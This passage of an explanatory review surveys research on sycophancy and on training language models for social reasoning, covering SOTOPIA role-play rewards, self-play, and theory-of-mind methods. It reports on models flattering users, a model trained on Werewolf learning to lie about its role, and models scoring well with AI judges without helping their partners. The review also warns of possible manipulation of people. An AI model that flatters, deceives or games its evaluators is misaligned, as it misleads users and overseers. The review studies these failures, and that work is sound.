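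The base models' 72 percent may reflect reasonable predictions about the user rather than flattery. In that test, the user describes her background and beliefs before asking a question. A model that only continues text might give the answer that such a person would give.

The crudest forms of sycophancy have become rare in some recent models. In a small test in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never accepted a false premise or withdrew an answer under pressure. Subtler forms persist. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies and found that every one gave more considerations in support of the participants than against them, with no significant trend since 2024. Some of that support may have been deserved, since the count doesn't take into account whether the participant was right.

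### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Some researchers think the main fault lies in rewarding each reply by itself. In their view, a question that leads to a better answer two turns later should get credit. Zhang and colleagues gave this credit by simulating a user for each meaning people had given to an ambiguous question. Each simulated user answered the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer. A clarifying question ranked higher when more of these users got the answer they expected. A direct answer won any tie, so that the model would not ask needlessly. Training on these rankings improved a combined measure of correct and complete answers by 4 to 5 points over standard preference training.

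Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, applied the idea to everyday requests such as advice on a job interview. One model played a person with a detailed biography, such as June, who owns a struggling bistro in Brooklyn. The model in training saw only her request and could ask up to three questions. GPT-4, which saw the biography, wrote an ideal reply g. The score of a conversation s about a request t was

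log p₀(g | t, s)

where p₀ is the probability under the original model. A useful question draws out facts that make the ideal reply easier to predict. For each person and request, the researchers generated ten conversations, fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest score, and repeated the process.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original's on 72 percent of tasks. Training the model on the questions alone made it lose the ability to answer, so it only asked more questions. Training it on GPT-4's ideal replies taught it to state personal details it had not been given. The version that worked used replies the model itself had written after receiving the person's answers. GPT-4's preference for that version fell to 65 and 62 percent when other models played the people, so it had partly adapted to one partner.

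Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used a more general reward. For each possible reply, they simulated the next few turns with a language model playing the user, and averaged over these continuations:

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task-success term compares the result with a reference solution, the middle term penalises long conversations, and another language model rates interactivity. One case resembles the message to Priya. A user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks what the user needs. A language model rated the code higher for immediate helpfulness, but the reward that took later turns into account was much higher for the question.

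The trained model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, solved 16.5 percent of hard mathematics problems, while the original model solved 12.5 percent when prompted to ask questions. On programming, the trained model scored 13 percent, up from 11. In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4 percent less time.

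On a question-answering test unlike its training tasks, the model asked for clarification on about 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent, and on about 28 percent of the clear ones, up from 10 percent. The gap between the two rates grew from 7 points to 25, so the model had learned something about when to ask, but it also made nearly three times as many unnecessary requests as before. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses separate rewards for asking useful questions and for knowing when to ask. The first credits each question for how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, and the second depends on whether the original request was ambiguous.

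Training methods that look further ahead still need a standard of success. These methods all reward a model for reaching an answer that someone has already written down. Without such an answer, a user who leaves a long conversation happy with a false reassurance would still rate the conversation highly.

### Poor understanding or the wrong aim

Someone who flatters well has to know what the other person wants to hear. Sycophancy could therefore show that a model understands people but uses that understanding badly. But in many tests, a model can be sycophantic with little understanding, because the user states her opinion and the model only has to repeat it.

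A better test is whether a model flatters more when it knows more about the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing the user's profile before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, which suggests the models were using what they knew about her. But a conversation with a different person also raised agreement, and a long impersonal text slightly lowered it, so some of the effect came from the social setting rather than knowledge of the user.

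The results in *FIGS* (2026) suggest both a wrong aim and limited understanding. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27 percent of test conversations with an ordinary prompt, but in only 3 percent with a prompt to put accuracy first. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure fell from 64 percent to 7. One instruction cannot have taught the models to recognise users' mistakes, so they must usually have been able to recognise them already.

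But the same instruction made the models worse at giving warranted support. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 1 to 16 percent, and Gemini's from 6 to 42 percent. In a smaller test, a version of the instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two of four models. A model that understood what each person needed could correct one and comfort another under the same instruction. These models seem to have become less agreeable towards everyone, including people who had good reason to expect support.

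## The view that it has to be learned by interacting with others

CollabLLM's training took the next several turns into account, but the model still only had to help a user get what she wanted. Much of social life is harder because the other person wants something too and can say no. People learn to handle this largely by trying. A boy who keeps changing the rules of a game, for example, finds that nobody will play with him. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, argue that models need the same kind of experience and can't get it by imitating fixed examples or answering one question at a time.

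La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science. In that theory, an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes the initiative and behaves socially, meaning that it can work out what other agents want, negotiate with them and win their cooperation. The researchers grant that language models can react and take the initiative, but developers train them "in isolation" to answer users' requests. When several models work together, their cooperation usually follows a script written in advance, and many of these systems amount to a majority vote. The researchers doubt that fine-tuning alone is enough and propose "social pre-training", in which models cooperate and compete with others and learn from the feedback.

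They cite the failures that Ullman and Shapira found on false-belief stories as evidence of the damage. But the cause can't be inferred from the failures alone, and later models trained to reason at length did much better on such stories. The argument is more plausible for behaviour in conversation, which the stories don't test.

Others think that text has already given models a good deal of social intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe a model's parameters as a residue of human communication. They compare RLHF to a parent correcting a child, and argue that this one-to-one correction cannot scale to billions of AI agents. They would rather design institutions for agents, with roles and norms like those of a courtroom, which works whoever the judge is. This might get many agents to behave well together without any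 of them understanding the others better. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) also starts from the dispositions models already have, and proposes studying how these affect their behavior in groups.

Putting models together doesn't achieve much by itself. Moltbook is a social network whose members are all AI agents. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, analysed its 3.5 million comments and found that 65 percent shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post they appeared under. But posting on Moltbook doesn't train an agent, and little depends on whether the agents understand each other. To test whether social understanding has to be learned through interaction, researchers need conversations in which misunderstanding has consequences and the results change the model.

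### Two role-players with private goals

Most of this research uses SOTOPIA, an environment that Xuhui Zhou, Maarten Sap and others introduced in 2023. Two role-players share a situation, and each has a character, a secret and a goal that the other cannot see. They take turns speaking. According to the instructions in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), a role-player should try its best to reach its goal while staying in character, and may leave if it has succeeded, feels uncomfortable or loses patience.

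Afterwards a judge, usually another language model, scores each role-player on seven dimensions. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its guidelines for human raters. Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy with him, and persuades him partly by offering to buy him a bubble tea.

| Dimension | Range | Donovan's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0 to 10 | 9 |
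| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0 to 10 | 2 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 3 |
| Money and material benefits | −5 to 5 | −1 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | 0 |

He loses a point for the price of the tea. Researchers most often report the goal score, for all 90 scenarios and for a subset of 14 hard ones.

### An early concession

We can tell from Donovan's score of 9 that the conversation went well, but not which of his remarks helped. Working that out is called credit assignment, and it matters most when a remark looks bad at first but helps later.

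In one of Jiang and colleagues' scenarios, Sophia wants to sell apples at $2.00 a pound and Mia, a retailer, wants to pay $1.50. The researchers' trained model, playing Sophia, offered $1.80 if Mia would buy in bulk. Suppose Sophia must choose in her first turn between making this offer and insisting on $2.00, and a judge immediately scores how far her remark advances her goal. The judge gives insisting 0.2 because it protects her price, and the offer −0.2 because it concedes part of it. Two turns later, Mia has left if Sophia insisted, but if Sophia made the offer, Mia signs a large order, worth 1.

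If training rewards each remark by its immediate score, Sophia learns to insist. To take the later turns into account, we add up the rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ from her three turns, with a discount γ for delay:

r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃

With γ at 0.9, the offer is worth −0.2 + 0 + 0.81 = 0.61, and insisting is worth only 0.2.

Giving every remark the final score would avoid this mistake, but a pointless insult in Sophia's second turn would then get the same score as the offer. When Yu and colleagues tried this, the model's goal score on the hard scenarios was 5.61, below the 6.76 it got from SFT on example conversations alone.

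### Sotopia-RL: credit in hindsight

Yu and colleagues' own method, Sotopia-RL, has a language model assign the credit once the conversation is over. First, GPT-4o played both parts in 100 scenarios. Then it reread each conversation and rated how much every utterance had contributed to the result. If G is the conversation's score and Aₜ is the contribution of utterance t, on a scale from 0 to 1, the utterance's reward is

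rₜ = G × Aₜ

They calculated such rewards for the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained, put them on a common scale and averaged them. Sophia's offer can get a high reward here because GPT-4o's input includes the later part of the conversation, where Mia accepts.

During training, however, the rest of the conversation doesn't exist yet, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict these rewards from the conversation so far. The model in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, first learned by SFT to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. It then wrote 16 versions of a single utterance, the reward model scored them, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

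The trained model's goal score on the hard scenarios rose from 6.76 to 7.81 when its partner was the SFT model. This gain depended on rating the utterances with hindsight. When the researchers repeated the training with ratings from a model that had seen only the conversation up to each utterance, the score was 6.69, no better than after SFT.

But the model in training never finds out how its partner would have answered each of the 16 versions. Sophia's offer earns credit if similar offers succeeded in GPT-4o's conversations with itself, whether or not this Mia would have accepted. With Sotopia-RL, a model therefore learns more about the usual consequences of a remark than about the consequences of its own remarks.

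The training also had side effects. The average utterance grew from 37 words to 77, and on the full set of scenarios the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61. The reward didn't include secrecy, and telling people things may well improve a relationship.

### OMAR: one model in every role

Jiang and colleagues' method, OMAR, trains a model through conversations in which what it says affects what happens next. A single model plays everyone in the conversation, with a different character and goal in its prompt for each role. This is self-play, which AlphaGo used to improve at the board game Go. As a simplification, all the participants speak at the same time in each turn, then read each other's words before the next turn.

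The base model is again the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which first went through a round of SFT. It then trained on about 3,200 SOTOPIA conversations, with up to five turns per participant. After each conversation, GPT-5 scored every participant on the seven dimensions, and the combined score was that participant's only reward.

Spreading one reward over thousands of tokens makes training very noisy, so OMAR assigns credit in two steps. It first treats each turn as a single move and passes the final reward back from turn to turn, which gives each turn its own advantage. It then treats that advantage as a reward at the end of the turn and distributes it over the turn's tokens. For example, the first step could credit Sophia's offer for the order that Mia signs later, and the second step would divide that credit among the offer's tokens. OMAR uses PPO instead of GRPO because GRPO compares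 independent attempts at the same task, and Sophia's result is not independent of Mia's.

Self-play makes progress hard to measure, because when the same model plays buyer and seller, a gain for one is often a loss for the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore had the OMAR model hold 100 conversations with the original model, and had a model trained by Sotopia-RL do the same. The OMAR model did moderately better on the SOTOPIA dimensions. It had a larger lead on five qualities not named in the reward, including empathy, persuasion and looking for a compromise.

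The comparison is biased towards OMAR, though, because GPT-5 judged it and also supplied the rewards in OMAR's training, while Sotopia-RL's rewards came from GPT-4o. A model trained on GPT-5's rewards is likely to score higher on empathy when GPT-5 is the judge.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to get the villagers voted out. No judge has to decide who won. When the trained model played the werewolves, their share of wins rose from about 55 percent to 72 percent. What it learned includes lying about its role, which requires at least some idea of what the other players will believe.

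One side always wins a game of Werewolf, so rewarding only the result could reward bad play. The small models began repeating the game's instructions or mixing languages, and still earned the full reward when their side won. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 check every utterance and cancelled the reward for those that failed. They report that training easily collapsed without such measures.

### SocialRL: a forecast at every turn

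*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines learning from whole conversations with feedback on every turn. After each utterance, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as progress towards the goal, handling of the other person's feelings, and consistency with the character. The utterance's score is the share of criteria it meets. The weights of the six qualities change during the conversation, with rapport counting more at the beginning and the goal counting more in the middle. The last turn's reward also includes a judge's verdict on the whole conversation.

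A second model, the value network, learns to forecast the total reward still to come from any point in a conversation. If Rₜ is the reward for turn t and V is the forecast, the basic measure of how well the turn went is

δₜ = Rₜ + γ · V(after the turn) − V(before the turn)

In the apple example, suppose the forecast is 0.4 at the start and changes to 0.9 if Sophia makes her offer or 0 if she insists. Then δ is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.21 for the offer and 0.2 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.2 for insisting. The offer now gets credit in the turn when Sophia makes it, before Mia has signed anything. SocialRL also adds a decreasing share of the δ values from later turns, and trains the model on the result with PPO.

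Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO suits conversations poorly because it measures every turn against a group average. At the fifth turn, a nearly settled negotiation has much better prospects than a quarrel, and a value network can account for this. With the same rewards, models trained with PPO reached the goal 9.9 percentage points more often than models trained with a version of GRPO that also covered whole conversations.

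The researchers trained four models and tested each with four partners, ranging from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to GPT-5.5. The table gives the average percentage of conversations in which the model reached its goal. For SOTOPIA-π, they used 259 scenarios they had set aside for testing. AgentSense is a separate test based on film and television scripts, with several characters per scene.

| Model | SOTOPIA-π, before | SOTOPIA-π, after | AgentSense, before | AgentSense, after |
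|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 30.5% | 52.3% | 46.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.3% | 52.3% | 58.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 50.8% | 54.7% | 73.3% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 52.4% | 59.6% | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 69.0% | – | 91.7% | – |

The improvement on AgentSense is the best evidence that some of what the models learned carries over to situations outside SOTOPIA. But the weakest model gained the most on both tests, and the strongest small model barely improved on AgentSense. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to stay in character and keep a conversation going, which better models can already do.

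The results for other ways of training Qwen2.5 also make it less clear how much of SocialRL's gain is due to interaction. SFT on example conversations, which involves no interaction, raised the model's SOTOPIA-π score from 42.3 to 47.4 percent, about half of SocialRL's gain. Sotopia-RL reached 48.6 percent. ArCHer, a method that learns from whole conversations but gets a reward only at the end, scored 41.6 percent, slightly below the original model. If seeing how a conversation turns out were what mattered most, we would expect ArCHer to have helped, although it differs from SocialRL in other ways too. In Wang and colleagues' ablations, the largest difference came from the turn-by-turn rewards, which are based on a language model's rating of each remark.

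### What the judge rewards

It therefore matters a lot how good those opinions are. Yu and colleagues asked people to score 28 conversations for each of several training methods, without telling them which method had produced each conversation. The table compares the average goal scores people gave with GPT-4o's scores on the hard scenarios. SOTOPIA-π, in the first row, is an earlier training method in which a model learns from GPT's conversations and from its own most successful ones.

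| Training | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| RL, rewarding the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Sotopia-RL: goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People's ratings improved, but only half as much as GPT-4o's. Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward barely changed people's ratings, though it was the bigger step by GPT-4o's scores. Yu and colleagues argue that the model had not merely learned to exploit its judge, because four other language models also rated Sotopia-RL above SFT. But language models may share biases, such as favoring longer and warmer replies. This problem may be smaller for SocialRL, because human ratings of 100 conversations closely matched its judge's, with a correlation of 0.93 on goals.

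A judge that agrees with people may still reward the wrong thing. In one SocialRL conversation, Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. When the untrained model played Ethan, Benjamin proposed a one-minute limit, and Ethan got 0 for his goal because the idea had not been his. When the trained model played him, Ethan suggested a timer, agreed to Benjamin's ninety seconds and got full marks, even though the one-minute limit was better for him. The score depended more on his visible influence on Benjamin than on whether he got what he wanted.

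Another weakness is that a model can make promises in a simulation without having to keep them. Jiang and colleagues' model, playing someone who wanted fried chicken, proposed having it that night and promised a salad bar the next day. They count this as a sign of social skill, as it would be between friends, but the simulation ends before the next day. Even a method that assigns credit across turns can't account for what would happen after the last one. Yu and colleagues themselves warn that models trained this way might manipulate or deceive people in ways that current tests miss.

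Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, ask whether such models learn social inference or only find phrases that score well. They have the model write a strategy before replying, and reward it for following the strategy when the goal scores of its possible replies are too similar to be informative. Their model beat GPT-4o's goal score on SOTOPIA by 7 percent. This result doesn't settle their question, because a language model judged both the strategies and the conversations.

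### Checking the plan instead of the conversation

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check some results with a program. Its test, HICO-Bench, has 180 everyday problems, such as splitting a bill or finding a time to meet. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Only Maya knows whether she can attend. If she can, Leo should only review a slide, and if she can't, he should present in her place. After talking, both write down what they think they have agreed. A program checks whether the two records match and whether the plan suits both people's circumstances, and a language model checks whether the conversation supports it.

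Every problem comes in two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is right in both. This serves the same purpose as the true-belief control in false-belief tests. If Leo always says "Don't worry, I'll take over," he may sound kind, but he will fail one of the two versions.

The test covered thirteen models, each paired with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Of the conversations that a judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for reaching the goal, 36 percent failed these checks. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54), but it succeeded in only 52 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for Gemini. So a model can learn to get high ratings while often missing the fact that matters most to the other person.

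Kang and colleagues then used the checks as a reward. After each turn, they asked the model what plan it would write down if the conversation stopped there, and tried that plan in both versions of the problem. Turns earned extra reward if they led to a plan that was right for the model's own version but not for the other. Qwen3's success rate rose from 20 to 28 percent, compared with 25 for ordinary PPO. But the share of plans that matched and worked rose only from 50 to 53 percent, and most of the gain came from conversations that fitted the plan better. The model didn't improve at dividing resources, such as a bill for repairing a fence.

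GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded more than 80 percent of the time without this training, so they became good at finding out what a partner needs in some other way. This doesn't show that interaction is unnecessary, because they are much larger models and their developers may have trained them on other kinds of interaction. The results do show that a few hundred practice conversations improve a small model by far less than the gap between it and the best general models.

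### Other partners and people

A model that practises with one partner may learn that partner's habits. Sotopia-RL's advantage over SFT on the hard scenarios was 1.5 points when GPT-4o played the other role, but only 0.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Self-play has a similar problem because a model that plays both roles always faces a partner that reasons as it does. SocialRL produced gains with all four of its partners, although Wang and colleagues mention that the trained models could be rigid when a partner did something unexpected, and that they sometimes compromised too much.

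Some evidence suggests that training transfers between tasks. Kang and colleagues' model also did better on SOTOPIA than the untrained one, though they had adapted their problems from SOTOPIA's situations. When they trained it separately on CaSiNo, in which two campers divide up supplies, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from 36 to 64 percent. That suggests the method works for more than one kind of task, but it is little evidence of transfer, because the model was trained on CaSiNo itself.

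SocialRL's main results cover only goals and relationships, and a model can do well on both without functional theory of mind, by being pleasant and persistent with everyone. AgentSense could provide more direct evidence about understanding, because it also tests whether a model has worked out what the other characters have not revealed.

The tests of all three methods used language models as partners, and Yu and colleagues leave conversations with people to future work. People read the transcripts, but the outcomes didn't affect them. CollabLLM's study of people writing documents comes closest to a test with human partners, but those people were asking for help and had no reason to hide what they wanted. A harder test would be to have the trained model negotiate with people who have private goals and real money at stake, and then ask them whether they would deal with it again.

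This work does not test La Malfa and colleagues' proposal to make cooperation and competition part of pretraining. Sotopia-RL, OMAR and SocialRL start from models that have already learned from text and from answering users, then add a comparatively small amount of practice.

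## The view that models need a built-in method for reasoning about minds

Sotopia-RL, OMAR and SocialRL reward what a model says to its partner and leave the model to work out for itself how to infer what the partner wants. Training on belief questions also leaves the method to the model, and some models learned a rule about who left the room first. Researchers who favour a built-in method conclude that designers should supply the reasoning, because rewarding outcomes doesn't ensure that a model learns it.

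In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a common failure in which a model picks an answer and then writes a justification for it. One of their questions is about Grimmo, a robot who lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human. He spins on the spot, and the story compares him to a dancer. When asked what Grimmo might be imitating, a model trained only on right answers went straight to the options and considered a cloud and a dancer, neither of which Grimmo could have seen. The right answer was a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind.

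### Inverse planning

The best-developed method, inverse planning, comes from cognitive science. Planning goes from beliefs and goals to actions. For example, someone who wants bread and thinks the corner shop is open walks there. Inverse planning works backward from an observed action to the beliefs and goals that would make it sensible. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it in 2009 as an account of how people understand each other.

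Suppose Tom walks past a nearby bakery to one farther away. Before he does so, we think there is a 20 percent chance that he prefers the far bakery and, if he has no preference, a 25 percent chance that he believes the near one is closed (20 percent overall). To update the overall chance of each explanation, we multiply it by the chance that Tom would walk past if that explanation were true, then divide by the overall chance that he would walk past, 0.39.

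| Possible explanation | Before | Chance he walks past | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He prefers the far bakery | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 46% |
| No preference, thinks the near one is closed | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 46% |
| No preference, thinks the near one is open | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 8% |

His walk makes the last explanation unlikely, but we still can't tell whether he has an unusual preference or just thinks the near bakery is closed. Knowing what he saw would help. If he had looked through the open door, he would know the near bakery was open. The products would then be 0.18 for a preference and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for no preference, so the chance that he prefers the far bakery would be 82 percent.

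In general,

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) · P(belief | what the person saw) · P(goal)

The Sally-Anne question uses the same model in the forward direction, from what Sally saw to what she believes and where she will look.

Earlier programs of this kind need someone to specify the possible goals and the effects of each action in advance. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) notes that this makes them hard to apply to open-ended language. Newer methods use a language model to supply some or all of these details.

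### Filtering the story

The simplest method supplies only the step of working out what a person knows. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) call it SimToM in *Think Twice*, after the theory that we understand others by simulating them, or imagining ourselves in their place. They first give the model a story and ask which events the character knows about. Then they give it only those events and ask the question. If the filtering works, the second prompt for a question about Sally doesn't mention that Anne moved the marble.

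SimToM raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-belief questions from 67 to 81 percent on ToMi and from 41 to 70.5 percent on BigToM, a set of everyday stories that GPT-4 wrote from templates. Combining SimToM's two steps in one prompt gave only 59 percent on ToMi and 51 percent on BigToM. When people filtered the stories, GPT-3.5 got 96 percent on both. Wilf and colleagues conclude that better perspective-taking would nearly solve these tests. But a person who removes everything Sally missed has already done the reasoning about her mind, so the model only has to locate the marble in the remaining story.

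Filtering works much less well in conversations. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) kept the whole story and had the model write down what the character does and doesn't know, for example "Liam does not know Owen moved the radish to the bottle". The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on false-belief questions in their tests.

| Prompt | ToMi | BigToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.6% | 41.1% | 10.8% |
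| Reason step by step | 55.3% | 56.1% | 49.1% |
| SimToM | 81.0% | 70.4% | 27.0% |
| PICTURE | 83.5% | 86.0% | 58.1% |

On FANToM's conversations, SimToM did much worse than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Jeon and Lee blame SimToM's strict format, because a model that has to return an edited story may delete something the character saw.

### Automated inverse planning

AutoToM, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), supplies the whole of inverse planning. A language model picks out the events and actions in a story, suggests what the character might have seen, believed or wanted, and estimates the probabilities. A program then combines them by Bayes' rule. AutoToM starts with as few mental variables as possible and adds others, or earlier events, if the answer is too uncertain. It scores each version of the model as

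− uncertainty − α × number of mental variables

where uncertainty is the entropy of the answer and α is the cost of each variable.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles on them without her knowledge, and she then starts making an anniversary bouquet with them. AutoToM first modeled only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed, and it gave a 50 percent chance that she thought they were fresh. It then added her goal and her action. A florist would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so her using them suggests she thought they were fresh. This is a good example of inverse planning, but the story had already said that she didn't know about the monkey.

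| Test | GPT-4o alone | With SimToM | With AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 79.9% | 88.3% |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 77.5% | 86.9% |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| MMToM | 44.0% | 51.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 47.6% | 81.4% |
| Average | 63.4% | 65.4% | 80.9% |

AutoToM's largest advantages over SimToM are on MMToM and MuMA-ToM, both of which passed Zhong and colleagues' audit for shortcuts. When the researchers specified the variables by hand, the average was 82.7 percent, so automating that choice lowered the average only slightly.

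AutoToM uses Bayes' rule to combine its estimates consistently, but the estimates come from the language model. Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes produces irrelevant hypotheses, assigns inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a relevant mental state. AutoToM also has to call the language model several times for each question.

### Guessing a partner's mind in conversation

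*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to SOTOPIA's conversations between role-players with private goals. Its model, ToMAgent, writes down its own state of mind and its guess about its partner's before each reply. To make training examples, the model writes two such notes at a point in a conversation and two replies for each note. A simulation continues the conversation for up to four turns after each reply, and another language model scores how far both sides reached their goals. The researchers fine-tune the model on the note-reply pairs whose scores average at least 9 out of 10, or on the best pair if none does.

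The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 when it talked to a copy of itself, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Version | Goal, all scenarios | Goal, hard scenarios | Relationship, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.26 | 5.26 | 0.58 |
| Prompted to write notes, no training | 7.30 | 5.86 | 2.17 |
| Trained on replies only | 7.43 | 5.70 | 1.36 |
| Trained on notes only | 7.46 | 6.30 | 2.40 |
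| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 7.67 | 6.32 | 2.33 |

On the hard scenarios, simply asking the model for notes helped more than training it on successful replies. This is good evidence that the extra step helps, but the notes also cover the model's own wishes and intentions, so some of the benefit may come from planning.

The training also rewards useful guesses, whether or not they are true. In one scenario, two friends are camping with a single blanket. If one guesses that the other is cold and so suggests taking turns, the conversation may go well, and ToMAgent would then learn from that guess even if the other was warm and just wanted the blanket.

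Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, keep several guesses open. GPT-4o lists three to five possible intentions of the partner and gives each a probability. After every remark, it estimates how likely the remark would be under each intention and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 sees the result before it speaks. The method measures confidence as

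C = 1 − H / log k

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and k is the number of intentions. With three intentions at 60, 30 and 10 percent, C is only 0.18. When confidence is low, the model should ask questions, and when it is high, it should pursue its goal.

Tracking intentions raised the model's goal score from 6.71 to 7.32, and telling it the partner's true intention raised the score to 7.62. Its overall score was slightly higher with tracking than with the truth (3.45 against 3.38), which Xia and colleagues attribute to the benefits of staying uncertain and exploring. But they didn't test a version in which GPT-4o simply gave Qwen its best guess, so some of the improvement may come from having a stronger model's help. On the hard scenarios, tracking raised the goal score by only 0.03 and the truth by only 0.24, so the main difficulty there seems to have been deciding what to do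 about the partner's intention.

### Rewarding the steps of the reasoning

Social-R1 changes what reinforcement learning rewards. It takes its steps from social information processing, a theory that psychologists have used to explain children's social adjustment. The model should notice the social cues, interpret them, work out what the people want and only then choose a response. Leaving out the changes in weight during training, the reward is

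format × [ w₁ · right answer + w₂ · right order + w₃ · sound content ] × length

GPT-4o checks whether the steps come in the right order. A separate reward model scores whether each step fits the story, and its choices matched experts' in 87.5 percent of 200 comparisons. The length term penalises repetition and reasoning that is too short or too long. The weights on order and content increase during training, so the reward depends mostly on the right answer at first.

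Wu and colleagues wrote ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and indirect speech. Many depend on a detail, such as a change that a character couldn't see. People got nearly 90 percent right, while OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each got less than 61 percent. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on 700 of the questions and kept 100 for testing.

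| Model and test | Before | Answer reward only | Full Social-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, average of eight tests | 58.2% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| 8 billion, average of eight tests | 58.8% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| 4 billion, ToMBench-Hard | 34.0% | 39.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 billion, ToMBench-Hard | 39.8% | 50.4% | 62.8% |

For the larger model, rewarding only the answer produced four-fifths of the average improvement. Most of the improvement therefore came from good questions, and outcome training was more reliable than the argument for built-in methods suggests. The other rewards mattered more for the smaller model and on ToMBench-Hard.

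The researchers also checked the reasoning behind 80 answers by hand. The larger model interpreted the cues correctly in 77.5 percent of cases with the full reward and in 71.3 percent without the reward for content. This supports the claim that rewarding content improves reasoning, but the difference is only five answers.

Zhong and colleagues tried a simpler reward that a program can check. Their model's reasoning errors often came from confusing whose mind a question was about, so they also rewarded it for naming the right person at each level of nesting. Accuracy on OpenToM and ToMATO rose one to two points.

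### Supplied methods against training

The clearest evidence against supplying models with a method comes from Zhong and colleagues, who compared approaches on OpenToM using the same 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 50 percent with SimToM and 57 percent with AutoToM, compared with 83 percent after SFT and 89 percent after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. This suggests that a developer who has plenty of questions like the ones a model will face should train it on them. Training also avoids the extra model calls that AutoToM makes for every question.

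But the training included OpenToM questions, while SimToM and AutoToM used no OpenToM examples, so the comparison doesn't show that training gives a model a better general method.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the same Qwen model, without training it, up to four answered questions in its prompt from the same group of stories as the new question. Its accuracy on OpenToM rose from 40.5 to 60.4 percent, about four times the gain from SimToM, which raised it to 45.6 percent. The answers may have included facts that helped with the new question. Examples also don't help every model: GPT-oss-20B's accuracy fell from 35.6 to 28.9 percent.

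AutoToM also depends on a model that can estimate probabilities well. It scored 75.5 percent on MMToM with GPT-4o, but only 57 percent in Zhong and colleagues' test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The two tests differed in other ways, but the smaller model's poor estimates probably explain part of the gap.

A fairer comparison would use a dataset that is also new to the trained models. Training on OpenToM helped the models little or not at all on ToMATO, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test SimToM or AutoToM on ToMATO, so we don't know which approach would have done better. AutoToM gained 10 points on OpenToM without training on it, which suggests it might have been competitive.

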